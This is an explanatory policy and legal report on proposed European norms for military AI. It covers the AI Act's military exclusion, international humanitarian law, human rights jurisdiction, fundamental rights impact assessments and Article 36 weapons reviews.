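# Proposed European norms for military AI on due diligence, human oversight and transparency

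## What European law leaves uncovered and who proposes to fill it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from maintaining vehicles to choosing targets. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, found no binding legislation on the use of AI in armed conflict, either in the EU or internationally.

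Since 2021 the European Parliament, researchers at several think tanks and a network of digital-rights campaigners have proposed norms to fill that gap. Some would legally bind states and others would be political commitments, though the proposals are not always clear about which. They cover fundamental rights, due diligence (the duty to look for foreseeable harm, take reasonable steps to prevent it, and keep checking), human oversight (arrangements that let people understand, supervise, correct and stop an AI system) and transparency.

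### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI includes much more than the weapons that choose their own targets, which public debate tends to focus on. In *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, Clapp (2025) lists logistics, intelligence analysis, training and cyber operations among the uses of military AI. For instance, armies use uncrewed vehicles to help with supply, where a failure mostly hurts the army itself.

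Military AI can affect civilians through intelligence work, where software sorts through more satellite images, drone footage and intercepted signals than any team of analysts could review. According to *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026), American forces reportedly used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to process satellite imagery and assess signals intelligence during the 2026 conflict with Iran.

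A decision-support system goes beyond analysis and proposes something, such as a target, to a person who decides. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American operators identify and strike targets and routes its proposals through the chain of command for approval. NATO's version, from the company Palantir, is on a long list of systems in service that an international commission on responsible military AI compiled and heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* summarised. The list also includes Israel's Harpy, which is an autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Harpy circles over an area and dives onto radar transmitters that it detects.

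On paper, Maven is very different from Harpy because a person must approve what Maven proposes. How much that approval matters depends on how much time the person has and what they can see, and much of the argument over European norms is about these conditions.

European governments are paying for more of this technology. The law firm CMS reports that the European Commission awarded close to €1 billion to 62 projects in the 2024 round of the European Defence Fund, the EU programme for joint defence research and development. The grants cover several fields, including AI, air defence, drones and quantum technology.

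### The military exclusion

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, requires transparency for a middle group such as chatbots, and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. According to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the requirements for civilian high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, are risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment.

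Those duties have not started yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the start for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028. Several of the proposals for military AI take the high-risk rules as their model, though no regulator has yet had to enforce them.

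Article 2(3) excludes from the Act any AI system placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers both public bodies and private firms, so a contractor that runs a targeting tool for an army is exempt, as is the army. Torregrosa Basco traces the breadth of the provision to the last stage of negotiations, when some member states objected that the draft would hurt European companies on the world market.

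Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives the official reasons for the exclusion. A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law. Courts use it to interpret the articles, but it creates no duties of its own. For military and defence uses, Recital 24 gives two reasons. The first is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states. The second is the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. The recital calls that law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the context of lethal force. For national security, the recital adds the operational needs of the services concerned and the national rules that already apply to them.

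The treaty argument concerns who may legislate, and it would hold even if military AI were wholly unregulated. The international-law argument is that another body of rules already covers military AI, and covers it better. Most of the proposals accept the treaty argument as an obstacle to work around, but dispute the international-law argument.

The scope of the exclusion depends on the word "exclusively". The recital applies the exclusion "if, and insofar as" a system serves the excluded purposes, so it depends on the purpose of each use, not on the technology. The same image-recognition software can therefore fall outside the Act at an air base and within it at a police station.

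| What happens to the system | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds it for armed forces, and only they use it | No | Nobody, under the Act |
| A police force, aid agency or other civilian body uses a military system, even temporarily | Yes, to that use | The body that uses it, unless the system already complies |
| A provider markets it for both military and civilian purposes | Yes, though armed forces remain free to use it for military purposes | The provider |
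| Armed forces take up a civilian system, with or without modifying it | Not to the military use | Nobody, for the military use |

AI systems often cross between military and civilian use. *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, Tech Policy Press, 2026) gives the example of the Spanish company Indra, which leads an EU-funded project on cyber defence for military networks and also offers IndraMind, a product for both defence operations and civil infrastructure. A product marketed for both would fall in the table's third row. It would come within the Act's scope, but whether it carried heavy duties would depend on whether its civilian use made it high-risk.

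Recital 24 of the Act directly addresses systems with both civilian and military purposes, though it does not call them "dual-use". Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, therefore overstated the gap when he told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. But because this language is in a recital, a regulator who wanted to enforce it would have to argue from the single word "exclusively" in the article. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* devote a section to the military exclusion. According to *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, in the legal journal eucrim, they call for a narrow reading of the Act's exclusions.

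Aljosa Ajanovic, a policy adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, made a harder criticism to Besliu. He argued that a check at the moment when a military system enters civilian life comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data, how they trained the model or what they assumed. The training data may be classified, or may come from people who never consented. This is a real weakness of the arrangement in the table's second row, which puts the burden on the body that takes over the system, very likely the party that knows least about how it was made. The Omnibus has temporarily widened this gap. A police force that adopts a military surveillance tool before December 2027 comes within the Act, but the high-risk duties that would matter most do not yet apply. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, with fines of up to €35 million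 or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### What international humanitarian law already requires

If international law is the better framework, the size of the gap depends on what that law covers. The main rules on attacks in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. All EU member states have joined the protocol, and these rules apply whatever tools an army uses.

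The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives; civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Clapp and Torregrosa Basco both describe proportionality more loosely, as keeping the response proportionate to the threat. The difference matters for software, because a system that estimated only how dangerous a target was would leave out the expected harm to civilians. The rule on precautions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military.

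Using a decision-support system does not remove any of an officer's duties. If the system marks a house as a command post, the officer in charge must still take feasible steps to verify that, weigh the likely deaths of neighbours against the advantage of destroying the house, and stop the attack if new information shows that it is only a home.

Article 36 of the Protocol also obliges states, before any battle, to conduct a weapons review, which is a legal check of each new weapon, means or method of warfare. In late 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that humanitarian law and human rights law apply at every stage of a military AI system's life. The resolution is not binding, but the treaty rules it refers to are.

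So the recital is right that military AI does not operate in a legal vacuum, but humanitarian law lacks detail. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a machine's recommendation, does not list what a supplier must disclose about a model, and imposes no general duty to log what the software recommended and what the officer did with it. Torregrosa Basco raises a more basic doubt. She warns that AI may misread a civilian who happens to be holding a weapon or a soldier who is trying to surrender, and she thinks software cannot make the moral judgement needed to weigh harm against advantage. This doubt applies most to autonomous weapon systems. With a decision-support system, a person still makes the judgement, at least formally, and the concern is whether that person has the time and information to make it well.

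Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, notes that humanitarian law already limits which means of warfare a state may choose. Romansky concludes that negotiators could therefore focus on working out which existing rules apply to military AI and how, and that a state that accepted the result would give up less freedom than it might fear.

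### Who proposes what

The earliest of the European proposals came in January 2021, before the AI Act, when the European Parliament adopted guidelines on military and civilian uses of AI by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, members called for an EU legal framework on AI that would include its military use, and for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems. They also wanted humans to be able to correct or switch off any system that behaved unexpectedly. Gilles Lebreton, the French member who steered the text through Parliament, presented it as preparation for the Commission's legislative proposal. The resolution was not binding, and the Act that followed took up only the civilian part of the request.

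Governments also disagree. Romansky contrasts Austria, a vocal supporter of a total ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems, with France, which stresses the importance of AI for strategic autonomy. Her own proposal, published in May 2025 by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of think tanks, is legally the most modest. It concerns confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information about national practice, that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. She does not ask for a binding EU statute on military AI, and says that global rules need not be as comprehensive as the AI Act. She suggests that negotiators could start with a shared overview of risks, as the Act's drafters did, and spend less time on definitions, which have taken up years of United Nations talks to little effect. She also wants the EU to align its civilian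 and military rules on AI.

Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, has moved towards firmer language over two years. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, July 2024), she suggested an EU framework for dual-use and military AI built on the Act's tiers of risk. She argued against leaving the matter to each state because the effects of military AI cross borders and because the European Defence Fund shows that member states can act together in defence. The first reason is stronger, since states that agree to share the cost of developing a system have not agreed to limits on how they use it. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the Fund is a research and development instrument that "does not go further than that".

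In April 2026 Csernatoni called for enforceable red lines at the European level, covering early innovation, procurement, export controls and battlefield doctrine. She grants that military AI saves lives, for example by helping air defences stop ballistic missiles, and that adversaries will field it whatever democracies decide. "Enforceable" implies law, but the article does not name a legal instrument. Two months later, in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, Csernatoni (2026) argued that the EU's forthcoming security strategy should settle which forms of human judgement, oversight and accountability Europe means to defend before its forces can fight at machine speed. Because a strategy is a political document, it could help prepare for red lines but could not enforce them.

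Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, published Torregrosa Basco's report in January 2026, when she was a researcher at its secretariat. She calls for binding law both within the EU and internationally. An EU regulation alongside the AI Act would cover research, development and market entry of military and dual-use AI, and EU funding would carry conditions against the most dangerous systems. She deliberately leaves battlefield use out of the regulation because she accepts that rules on use would probably need a change to the EU treaties. Internationally, she wants a treaty on military AI or, if that proves too ambitious, a new protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade.

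In an April 2026 paper for the Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep), a think tank in Freiburg and Berlin, Küsters and Conradie ask Parliament and the Council to negotiate a binding regulation on member states' use of AI in military targeting. It would require meaningful human control, meaning that a person's part in a decision must be informed and able to change the outcome. They observe that the United States and Israel already give a human operator formal authority to approve or veto each target. In their view, serious errors happened anyway because the surrounding organisation rewarded speed, trained operators poorly and left them unable to see how the software had reached its answer. They therefore argue that merely requiring a person in the process would change nothing.

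For that reason they want the regulation to cover not only autonomous weapon systems but also what they call "autonomy-enabling" systems, meaning software that only makes recommendations but whose design, pace or opacity makes genuine human review unlikely. Much of their evidence about live operations comes from press investigations, and they acknowledge that the simulations they cite may not predict battlefield behaviour. But their argument about scope requires only that a person can hold a veto and still lack the means to use it.

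Küsters and Conradie also address the objection that Europe would restrict itself while Russia and China remained free. They concede that unilateral limits have disadvantages that rivals would not share, but argue that democracies should accept limits anyway because an adversary's unlawful killing does not excuse one's own. They add that such limits will last politically only if other states can verify and match them. They suggested that legislators could reopen the AI Act's military exclusion during the simplification of the Act then under way, as an alternative to a separate regulation. Three months later, that reform became the Digital Omnibus, a regulation whose stated subject is simpler implementation of the existing rules.

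EDRi's position is the least specific about legal form. In March 2026 Ajanovic called for prohibitions, safeguards, oversight and human rights protections that apply to military and national security AI itself, and not only to systems that later pass into civilian use. Prohibitions are normally laws, but he named no instrument in his remarks to Besliu. EDRi starts from the concern that the state may one day watch people at home with tools first built against an enemy, while the think tanks mostly start from war and the people an attack might kill. Ajanovic points to surveillance technology that governments developed to detect terrorists and then used against street activists.

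Some arguments for common rules are more practical than humanitarian. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* warn that, without at least a baseline standard for particular military uses, allies will struggle to field systems that work together. For example, an army's rules might forbid it to act on an ally's targeting software.

### The objection that defence rules already exist

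Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, disputes the premise that military AI is ungoverned. He told Besliu that defence systems must already meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". When an army buys a missile or a radar, it sets requirements, tests against them and restricts how its units may use the equipment. Software goes through the same process. Gambula adds that the EU could not copy the central oversight that the US Department of Defense exercises through its chief AI office, because defence is the responsibility of sovereign member states. But those states can choose to adopt common European reference points. He mentions the European Defence Standards Reference System, which supports technical interoperability, and the commitments that states make under Permanent Structured Cooperation, the EU's framework for joint defence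 projects.

Gambula's objection refutes the looser claim that military AI operates without any rules. It also gives drafters of new rules a reason for caution, since new checks could duplicate work that procurement offices already do. It is a weaker argument against adding any rules, because by his own account the common frameworks are optional and each state makes the final decision. The protection a civilian receives may therefore depend on whose army is attacking. His two examples concern whether equipment works together and whether states develop it jointly, and a system can meet both aims while giving its operator no way to question a target.

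When Clapp wrote in April 2025, the European Defence Agency, which helps member states develop military capabilities together, was still mapping the requirements for a common EU framework to validate and certify military AI. Frank Slijper, an arms-trade specialist whom Besliu also interviewed, doubts that checks at purchase would be enough. He argues that military AI systems change constantly after delivery and would need continuing monitoring even to show that they meet civilian requirements. Once a project ends, no EU institution has the authority to monitor a system that the European Defence Fund has paid for.

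## The fundamental rights that the norms are meant to protect

Two European texts protect most of the rights at stake. The European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, binds every EU country and 19 others, and people who believe a state has violated their rights can bring a case against it at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union binds the EU's institutions, as well as member states when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg interprets it. Neither text exempts armed forces, but both apply to them only in some situations.

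### Whose rights military AI affects

The right to life is the most important right for civilians near the fighting. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, describes four digital tools, some of them using AI, that Israeli forces used in Gaza. The organisation found that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increased the risk to civilians. This finding does not establish how many deaths the tools caused.

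According to the briefing, AI can also reproduce and amplify discrimination in ways that are hard to detect. For example, if an army has mostly arrested young men from one district, a model trained on its records may treat living there as a sign of belonging to an armed group. Victims of such an error have a right to a remedy under Article 13 of the Convention and Article 47 of the Charter, but they can hardly seek one if they do not know that the system exists.

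Dignity, the subject of the Charter's first article, is harder to turn into a rule. Critics of AI targeting argue that a decision to kill someone requires human judgement about that person, which statistical inference cannot replace. But an appeal to dignity does not by itself distinguish AI targeting from older ways of fighting, since artillery crews have long fired at people they never saw. The appeal is more useful when it supports a specific demand, such as giving an officer time to examine the evidence.

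Outside war, the main concern is privacy. The UN Human Rights Council (2022) asked its Advisory Committee to study how new military technologies affect human rights. *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies*, which the campaign group Privacy International wrote for that study, describes an increasingly blurred line between military and civilian technology. The committee's 2025 report to the council includes security forces' activities in the military domain.

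Soldiers have rights too. No one may attack an enemy soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. An army's own members have rights that their employer must respect, including rights to rest and privacy when software plans their shifts or monitors how tired they are.

### When the EU Charter applies

The Charter applies to a member state only where another rule of EU law governs the situation. Governments have argued that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union places everything they do for national security outside EU law. The EU Court has repeatedly rejected that argument.

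In *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020), which also covered the French case La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies store customers' traffic and location data or hand it over. It ruled that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate storage or transfer of such data, even to protect national security, though a state facing a serious and genuine threat may order storage for a limited time. Privacy International's *Ruling by EU’s highest court* states that EU law applies whenever a government forces telecoms providers to process data. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) explains that the remaining exemption is narrow and concerns the activities of intelligence agencies. The Charter therefore covers a military intelligence service's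 order to a phone company for location data to use in its targeting model, but not the service's interception of radio signals with its own antennas.

The AI Act's military exclusion, by contrast, covers private firms as well as public bodies. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that this contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. That may go too far, because the Court held that a government cannot avoid an applicable EU law by invoking national security, not that every new EU law must cover national security. Vogiatzoglou also points out that the exclusion leaves data protection law in place. If an army's system uses personal data that a phone company or police force first collected, data protection law and the Charter can still apply.

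The Court of Justice of the European Union looked more closely at military life in its *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021). B. K., a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army, spent seven days a month on uninterrupted guard duty. The ministry paid eight hours of each day as work and gave him only a stand-by allowance for the rest, so he sued for overtime. The Court held that EU working-time law excludes particular activities, including military operations, operational training and responses to exceptional events, but not armed forces as a whole. The law normally covers administration, maintenance, repair and health care, unless they form part of an operation or the immediate preparation for one. B. K. did not win on every point, since the Court allowed states to pay less for stand-by time than for active work.

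The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* records that working-time law gives specific form to the right to rest in Article 31(2) of the Charter. An army that used software to draw up its guard rota would still have to give its soldiers that rest. Drafters of norms for military AI could borrow the Court's method of sorting military work by activity. They could then apply ordinary duties to AI that schedules vehicle repairs and separate rules to AI that helps direct fire. The ruling gives little support for EU rules on targeting, because the judges excluded actual military operations from working-time law.

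The Charter applies directly to the EU's missions abroad. In KS and KD, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) partly overturned a lower court's refusal to hear two people who accused the EU's rule-of-law mission in Kosovo of violating fundamental rights. Lonardo (2024) notes that this was the first time the Court accepted jurisdiction over claims for damages against the EU's civilian or military missions. The Court still refuses to review political and strategic choices. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), judges may examine a mission's failure to remedy breaches in individual cases, but not the resources it received. On that basis, a court could probably examine how an EU mission treated someone whom its software had wrongly flagged, but could not review the decision to equip the mission with that software.

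### When the Convention applies, at home and abroad

The European Convention on Human Rights does not depend on EU law and has no general exemption for defence. It protects everyone within a state's jurisdiction, including people on its own territory. An army that watches its own population must therefore justify the intrusion under Article 8, the right to private life. A state fighting an invader on its own soil must also uphold the Convention rights of the people who live there, at least in areas it still controls. Abroad, jurisdiction depends on how much control the state has over an area or a person.

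| What the armed forces do abroad | Does the Convention apply? | Leading cases |
|---|---|---|
| Occupy an area or otherwise control it effectively | Yes, with all its rights | Cases on northern Cyprus |
| Hold a prisoner | Yes, for the rights relevant to the prisoner | *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014) |
| Take responsibility for security in an area, or run a checkpoint | Yes, for people under their authority | *Al-Skeini v. the United Kingdom* (2011), *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) |
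| Carry out a planned campaign of attacks to take territory | Yes | *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) |
| Fight another army for control of an area amid chaos | No, in the five-day war of 2008 | *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021) |
| Carry out a single airstrike on territory they do not control | No, in NATO's 1999 campaign in Yugoslavia | *Banković v. Belgium* (2001) |

The Georgian ruling drew wide criticism because it seemed to leave the most violent part of a war outside the Convention. The European Court of Human Rights limited that ruling's effect in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). It found that Russia's attacks on Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 were extensive and strategically planned, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos", and that Russia had therefore exercised authority and control over the people its attacks affected. The 2025 ruling covers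 events only up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

The ruling's meaning for other armies is less clear. Khachatryan (2025) concludes in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* that launching and directing sustained, organised attacks is now enough to bring the victims under the Convention. The Court's wording is narrower, tying jurisdiction to Russia's aim of gaining and keeping control of Ukrainian territory, and the Court discussed the NATO airstrike decision without overruling it. A European air force that used AI targeting in a campaign with no territorial aim could still argue that the people it hit were outside its jurisdiction. New norms would add the most protection for these people, because the Strasbourg Court might never hear their case.

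### How human rights law and humanitarian law fit together

Where the Convention does apply to a war, judges must still decide what it permits. Article 2 allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. Humanitarian law is more permissive. Police who bombed a hideout where gang members were asleep would violate Article 2, but humanitarian law lets an army bomb a barracks where enemy soldiers are asleep, even if civilians nearby are killed, as long as those deaths are not disproportionate.

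The Convention's drafters foresaw this conflict. Article 15 lets a state derogate from, or formally suspend, some of its duties in wartime. It also makes an exception to the right to life for deaths from "lawful acts of war", but no state has used that exception, according to the Human Rights Law Centre, which made a submission in the Ukrainian case.

The European Court of Human Rights interprets the Convention in the light of humanitarian law. It held that humanitarian law never completely excludes the Convention's guarantees, and that judges should reconcile the two as far as possible. It also conceded that this may sometimes be impossible without a derogation.

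The Court's findings on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 illustrate its approach. In July 2014 a Buk missile launcher supplied by Russia shot down the airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The launcher's crew most likely mistook it for a military aircraft. Without the rest of the Buk system, the launcher's radar could recognise only its own side's military aircraft as friendly, and it marked every other aircraft, including airliners, as hostile.

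The judges first held that humanitarian law did not permit the attack, because firing the launcher on its own, with no other way of identifying targets, violated the rules of distinction and precautions. Since the attack was not a lawful act of war, the two bodies of law did not conflict, and the judges found a violation of Article 2. They found a further violation because Russia had failed to protect civilian flights from a risk that it knew about or should have known about. Russia could, for instance, have warned airlines or asked air traffic controllers which civilian planes were nearby.

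Target-recognition software could have the same defect if it labelled everything unfamiliar as hostile, although the judgment does not concern AI. A state that fielded such software would need another reliable way to identify civilians and evidence that its officers had used that method. Russia disclosed nothing about how the crew had checked the target, and the Court inferred that no one had taken further steps to verify it. A government that could not show how its officers checked an AI recommendation might face a similar inference.

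The Court left open whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the rule of distinction. Khachatryan quotes a passage on such mistakes as the Court's own, but it comes from the judges' summary of the Human Rights Law Centre's submission. This matters for AI because an officer may check a system's recommendation as carefully as conditions allow and still believe it when it is wrong.

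### The objection that rights language adds only confusion

In the same case, the British government argued that humanitarian law should be the main standard in war. It accused Russia of flagrant violations, but it was concerned about lawful operations that other states might undertake in future, such as peacekeeping. It argued that states designed humanitarian law for war and that every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions, whereas judges developed many European Convention principles for life at home. Adding those principles to the law of war could in effect change the rules that states had agreed. There is also a practical worry, because an officer in a coalition needs one clear rule and allies outside Europe are not parties to the European Convention.

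The word "proportionate" has two meanings. In human rights law, force is proportionate if it goes no further than a legitimate aim requires. In humanitarian law, the test compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. If a norm required officers to use a targeting system "proportionately" without specifying the test, they would have to guess which one applied. The norms should explicitly use the tests of humanitarian law for choosing targets in an armed conflict.

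But that is no reason to leave rights out. The Strasbourg Court has rejected the view that humanitarian law displaces the Convention, and Britain itself accepted that Convention rights could matter where humanitarian law does not address an issue, as is often the case with AI. Humanitarian law has few rules on collecting personal data to train a model, and it does not govern peacetime surveillance at home. The Convention can also give a bereaved family an international court to complain to, which humanitarian law does not.

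The official reason for the AI Act's military exclusion does not establish that humanitarian law applies instead of human rights law. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper on the draft Act by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, proposed that the recital explaining the exclusion name human rights law alongside humanitarian law. The adopted recital refers only to "public international law", but that term includes human rights treaties.

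### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act sets out a procedure that could turn these rights into practical checks. It requires certain organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most stand-alone high-risk systems. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Act excludes military uses. Otherwise armed forces, as public bodies, would often have to carry out these assessments. The duty starts in December 2027, like the other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

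Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires six pieces of information. The table lists them in order, with suggestions for what each would need to include for a military system.

| What the assessment must describe | What a military version would add |
|---|---|
| 1. The work in which the organisation will use the system | The decisions that follow, such as detention or attack, and the law that governs each |
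| 2. How long and how often it will use the system | The pace expected in combat, which may be far higher than in exercises |
| 3. The people and groups likely to be affected | Civilians near targets, medical and aid workers, people trying to surrender, and the army's own soldiers |
| 4. The specific harms they risk, taking account of information from the provider | Deaths and injuries from mistaken identification, with error rates for different groups and conditions |
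| 5. How human oversight will work | Who can reject a recommendation, and what happens if communications fail |
| 6. What the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain | When to suspend the system, who investigates, and how a civilian abroad can seek redress |

The organisation then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act for that type of system. Article 27 does not require the organisation to get the authority's approval before using the system. The organisation must update the assessment when the facts change. It may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case and build on a data protection impact assessment it has already done.

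Even civilian bodies will find it difficult to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* that established impact assessments examine a single right or a group of related rights, whereas Article 27 of the Act seems to require a review of every right that a system might affect. When they wrote, the EU's AI Office had not yet produced the questionnaire that organisations are supposed to use. They also list the rights named in Recital 48 of the Act, which correspond to 23 articles of the Charter. The right to life is not among them, so a military questionnaire that copied the list would omit the right that matters most in an attack.

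### What a military version would have to change

Article 27 does not oblige anyone to consult the people affected, though a recital suggests involving their representatives, independent experts and civil society groups. An army cannot ask the residents of a future battlefield for their views without revealing where it expects to fight. It could instead consult people who know how mistakes happen in war, such as aid workers, refugees from earlier conflicts and doctors who have treated the wounded. Disability organisations could point out that a camera may mistake a crutch for a rifle. The army should also consult the soldiers who will operate the system, since they know how much an operator can check under pressure. For a system that watches people in its own country, the army could consult much as a civilian body would.

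Some of the assessment would have to stay secret, because an enemy could use details of a sensor's range, its detection thresholds or the conditions in which it fails. But reviewers most need to know where the system fails. One answer is to give reviewers with security clearance the full document and remove only the sensitive details from the version that others see. There is much less reason to hide the system's general purpose, the groups at risk or how to make a complaint. This does not settle how much the public should see.

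A market surveillance authority may lack the security clearance and military expertise to review an assessment. Officers in the chain of command have both, but may be under pressure to approve a system their commander wants. An independent office with access to secret files would be a better reviewer. Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, who protects soldiers' basic rights and can demand files from the defence ministry, is a partial model. To review AI, such an office would need technical staff and a mandate that also covered civilians abroad. It would also need the power to return an inadequate assessment, which would go further than Article 27. Its work would be separate from a weapons review, which may not cover software used only to watch people.

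### From a battlefield to a border

Suppose an army buys a surveillance system of drones, thermal cameras and software that finds people at night, follows them across open country and flags those who move like fighters. Some years later, the country's border police adopt it to find people crossing between official checkpoints. There is already interest in using such equipment at borders. Human Rights Watch mentions Roborder, an EU border-protection tool designed to operate drones in swarms, though it does not suggest that Roborder began as a military system.

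As long as only the army uses the system, humanitarian law governs any attack based on the system's flags, and the Convention also applies if the army has enough control over the area or the people. The gravest error would be to mistake a farmer for a fighter and kill him. A military assessment would record how often the system mistakes a farmer for a fighter, how it performs on children or people carrying tools, and where the training footage came from.

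When police use an AI system at the border, the AI Act applies. EU law on borders and asylum also applies, and so the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does too. Nobody there is a lawful target merely because the system flags them. The people affected include asylum seekers, children, local residents and people in need of rescue. Their rights include privacy, non-discrimination, the right to asylum and protection from return to a country where they would face torture. Even an accurate system can harm these rights. It could detect a family near the border and help guards push them back before they can ask for asylum.

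From December 2027, the police would have to complete the six parts of the assessment before first using the system. They could describe their own patrols, the hours of use, and the people who cross or live near the border. The fourth part would be harder because it draws on information that the provider did not have to supply under the AI Act while the system was purely military. If the army had already carried out a military assessment, the police could start from its record of errors and data sources. They could not copy its conclusions, because a level of error that an army accepts when looking for armed fighters may be unacceptable when looking for families. The police would also need to decide who checks each flag before a patrol sets out, and how someone can challenge a wrong one. EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data.

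The government might try to avoid these duties by calling the border operation a matter of national security. Vogiatzoglou reports fears that states will stretch the national security exclusion in this way, and notes that they share no definition of the term. But the EU Court has set a high threshold, requiring a threat capable of seriously destabilising the country's basic structures. Ordinary irregular crossings would not meet it, though governments that describe crossings from Belarus as a hybrid attack may argue that these crossings do.

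The case is harder if soldiers operate the system at the border themselves. In its paper on the draft Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked a similar question about peacekeepers who use facial recognition. The adopted Act still does not define "military purposes". Because the exclusion depends on the purpose of each use, the Act would not cover soldiers who use the system to stop an armed incursion, but it should cover those who use it to help the police find migrants, though no EU court has yet ruled on the point.

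## Checks by armed forces before and after a system enters service

A fundamental rights assessment identifies the people whom a military AI system could harm. Armed forces have to examine the system itself to learn how likely that harm is and how to reduce it. For a state, due diligence therefore means a sequence of checks in which it defines the intended use, assesses the risks, tests the system, reviews its legality, decides whether to approve it, monitors it in service, and reviews it again after a change.

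Each check depends on earlier ones. Testers cannot choose realistic trials until someone has specified the terrain, weather and targets, and lawyers need test results to judge whether a system can distinguish soldiers from civilians. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which concerns American defence AI, groups similar work into three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. The framework organises the evidence around explicit claims. One such claim might be that a system mistakes fewer than 1 per cent of civilian lorries for missile launchers in daylight.

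### Where the duty comes from

The most specific legal source is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A review can therefore end in a ban or in conditions on use (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds the state, which for European states includes the European Convention on Human Rights.

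The duty to review a weapon starts when a state first studies it. The review can be light at that stage but should become more thorough once development begins. A state that buys a finished system must conduct its own review, even if the manufacturer or another government has already declared the system lawful. The buyer may plan to combine the system with equipment that the manufacturer never considered.

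Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions imposes a broader duty on states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Buchan concludes that a state cannot meet this duty without reviewing new weapons before its forces use them. But he considers this review requirement narrower than Article 36, since it requires no review during research and covers only humanitarian law. The distinction matters most for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. Both conduct reviews, though the United States does so as policy and denies that customary law requires them.

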